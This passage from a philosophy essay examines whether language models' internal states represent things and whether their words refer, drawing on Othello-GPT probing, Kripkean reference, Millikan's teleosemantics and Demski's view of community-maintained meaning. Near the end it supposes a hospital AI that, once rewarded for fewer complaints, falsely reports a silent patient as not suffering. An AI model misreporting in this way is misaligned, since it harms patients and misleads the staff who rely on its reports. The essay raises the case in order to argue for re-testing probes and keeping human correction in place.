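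Othello-GPT also did well on the second test. When researchers edited the activations to change a piece, the network predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. Results for value-like concepts are weaker, as Sadeghi and Becker found when they used truthfulness probes to steer models.

The third criterion is the most disputed. Harding includes it because representation should explain success and misrepresentation should explain failure. *Representation in large language models* rejects it, arguing that neither explains anything alone. It also objects that Harding ties representation to a particular task, which makes it harder to generalize about what a network represents. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* finds the criterion redundant for beliefs because it already requires them to be accurate. It adds that a network's beliefs should cohere and that the network should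 encode them uniformly.

None of these tests depends on how the network was formed, so a chance duplicate would pass whenever the original did. The researcher's choice of task, rather than the network's history, determines what counts as an error. For "suffering", the choice of examples matters just as much. A probe trained on stories in which the characters who suffer also say so could detect either suffering or talk of it. To distinguish the two, the researcher would need stories about people who hide their pain or pretend to be in pain. Even then, success would show only that the network tracks suffering as stories depict it.

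### Do a language model's words refer?

Whether a network's words refer is a separate question from what its internal states are about, because words have a history outside the network.

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, compare two ways the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" could appear. Ants might trace it by accident as they cross the sand, or a student called Luke might send it in a text message. The ants' pattern isn't about anyone. Luke's message is false, since Kurt Gödel proved the theorem, but it is about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, even if that sentence is all Luke has ever read about him. The name refers to Peano in Luke's message because Luke got it from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano.

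Language models also get their words from people, so their lack of eyes and hands doesn't by itself prevent those words from referring. Mandelkern and Linzen imagine Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen. If he learned to converse through it, most people would accept that his words referred to things outside the chamber.

It is still unclear whether a model belongs to the community in the way Luke does. Mandelkern and Linzen think it seems to, because it converses in ordinary ways, but they leave the question open. A speaker may need to intend to use a word as others do. They argue that this intention can't be very reflective, since young children refer to things without thinking about language communities. They also grant that a model may belong to many communities at once, which could make its reference indeterminate.

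Others reach similar conclusions by different routes. Cappelen and Dever, in *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), hold that the standard theories are modeled too closely on human beings and must be made more general before they apply to AI. They start from Kripke's account of names and adapt ideas from teleosemantics to explain how a machine's state could represent the thing named as having some property. Butlin has argued that chatbots' words can refer but those of plain language models can't. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald deny that models belong to our language communities, but think the models' words refer anyway because the models are sensitive to whether their training data is intelligible. According to *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026), Koch argued in 2025 that names and certain other terms in generated text inherit their reference from the training data.

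Sceptics focus on the intention that borrowing a referent requires. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) points out that on Kripke's own account, this must be a deferential intention, meaning an intention to use the word for whatever the others use it for. If a model has no intentions, then like the ants it cannot borrow a referent. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* raises a milder worry, that reference becomes too thin if it is only a historical link from an output, through the training data, to an object.

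Millikan's theory suggests an answer to the sceptics that doesn't depend on intentions. Jacob, in *Millikan's Teleosemantics and Communicative Agency*, says the theory explains why people go on reproducing conventional signs, and so why communication remains stable. When a model writes "suffering", it reproduces a word that people kept in use because of what it did for them, whereas the ants copied nothing. By Millikan's definition, such a copy can have the function of the earlier items. This extends the theory, and it gives the word a referent without implying that the model means anything by it. Similarly, Coelho Mollo and Millière stress in summarizing their argument that having internal states with content doesn't entail having a mind or understanding language.

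Demski adds that a community actively maintains the meanings of its words. If Demski used "wire" to mean a hose, someone would object. Demski would still mean a hose, because one person was optimizing the word to correspond to hoses, but "wire" wouldn't mean hose, because the community's more powerful process works against that use. The same process explains why a liar's statement that the sun is green today still means that the sun is green, even though the liar didn't choose the words to fit the facts. On this view, pedantry is useful even when everyone has understood, because it keeps the language coherent. Demski regards much of the work on making AI systems transparent as an attempt to bring them into the community, which people can do only if they can tell when an AI is being honest.

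### What further training does to "suffering"

Suppose a hospital's AI learned the word "suffering" from human writing and then adopts a new theory of the nervous system. If the AI keeps using the word as one it shares with people, the new theory doesn't change what the word refers to. Luke could refer to Peano despite being wrong about almost everything to do with him, and most people mean elms by "elm" even though they can't tell an elm from a beech. Putnam's explanation is that they defer to experts on trees. There is no equally clear group of experts on suffering, since patients and doctors can both be wrong about a case. Deference can still preserve what "suffering" refers to, but the AI may have nobody to ask what that is.

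Further training is more of a threat. Suppose the hospital now rewards the AI whenever complaints go down. The internal state that used to respond to signs of pain gradually comes to respond to signs that a patient will complain. When one patient is in pain but too weak to complain, the AI reports that this patient isn't suffering.

The report is false, because the word still has its English meaning and the hospital's staff will read it that way. But the state behind the word may be doing just what the latest training shaped it to do. A theorist who counts only recent selection will say that the state now represents likely complaints, just as a penguin's flipper is no longer for flying. One who gives more weight to earlier training could say that the state's function is still to track pain and that it has begun to fail at it. So the word can keep its human referent by deference while the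 state acquires a new one, and the AI's treatment of the patient depends on the state.

This gives developers a reason to refit their probes after each round of training and to test again whether the AI uses what the probes detect, with examples that include patients who suffer quietly. Because the false report is in English, a nurse who knows the patient can contradict it, and the hospital can train the AI on the correction.

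The meaning of the word "suffering" could change if people stopped making such corrections. The philosopher Gareth Evans pointed out that "Madagascar" once named part of the African mainland and came to name the island through a traveler's misunderstanding, though nobody meant to change it. If AI systems wrote mostly for one another and learned mostly from one another's text, they might keep using "suffering" because it helped them sort cases or allocate staff. For a while people would be right to say that the systems were misusing an English word. But eventually, even if each system deferred faithfully to the others, they would be speaking their own language, in which "suffering" referred to something else.
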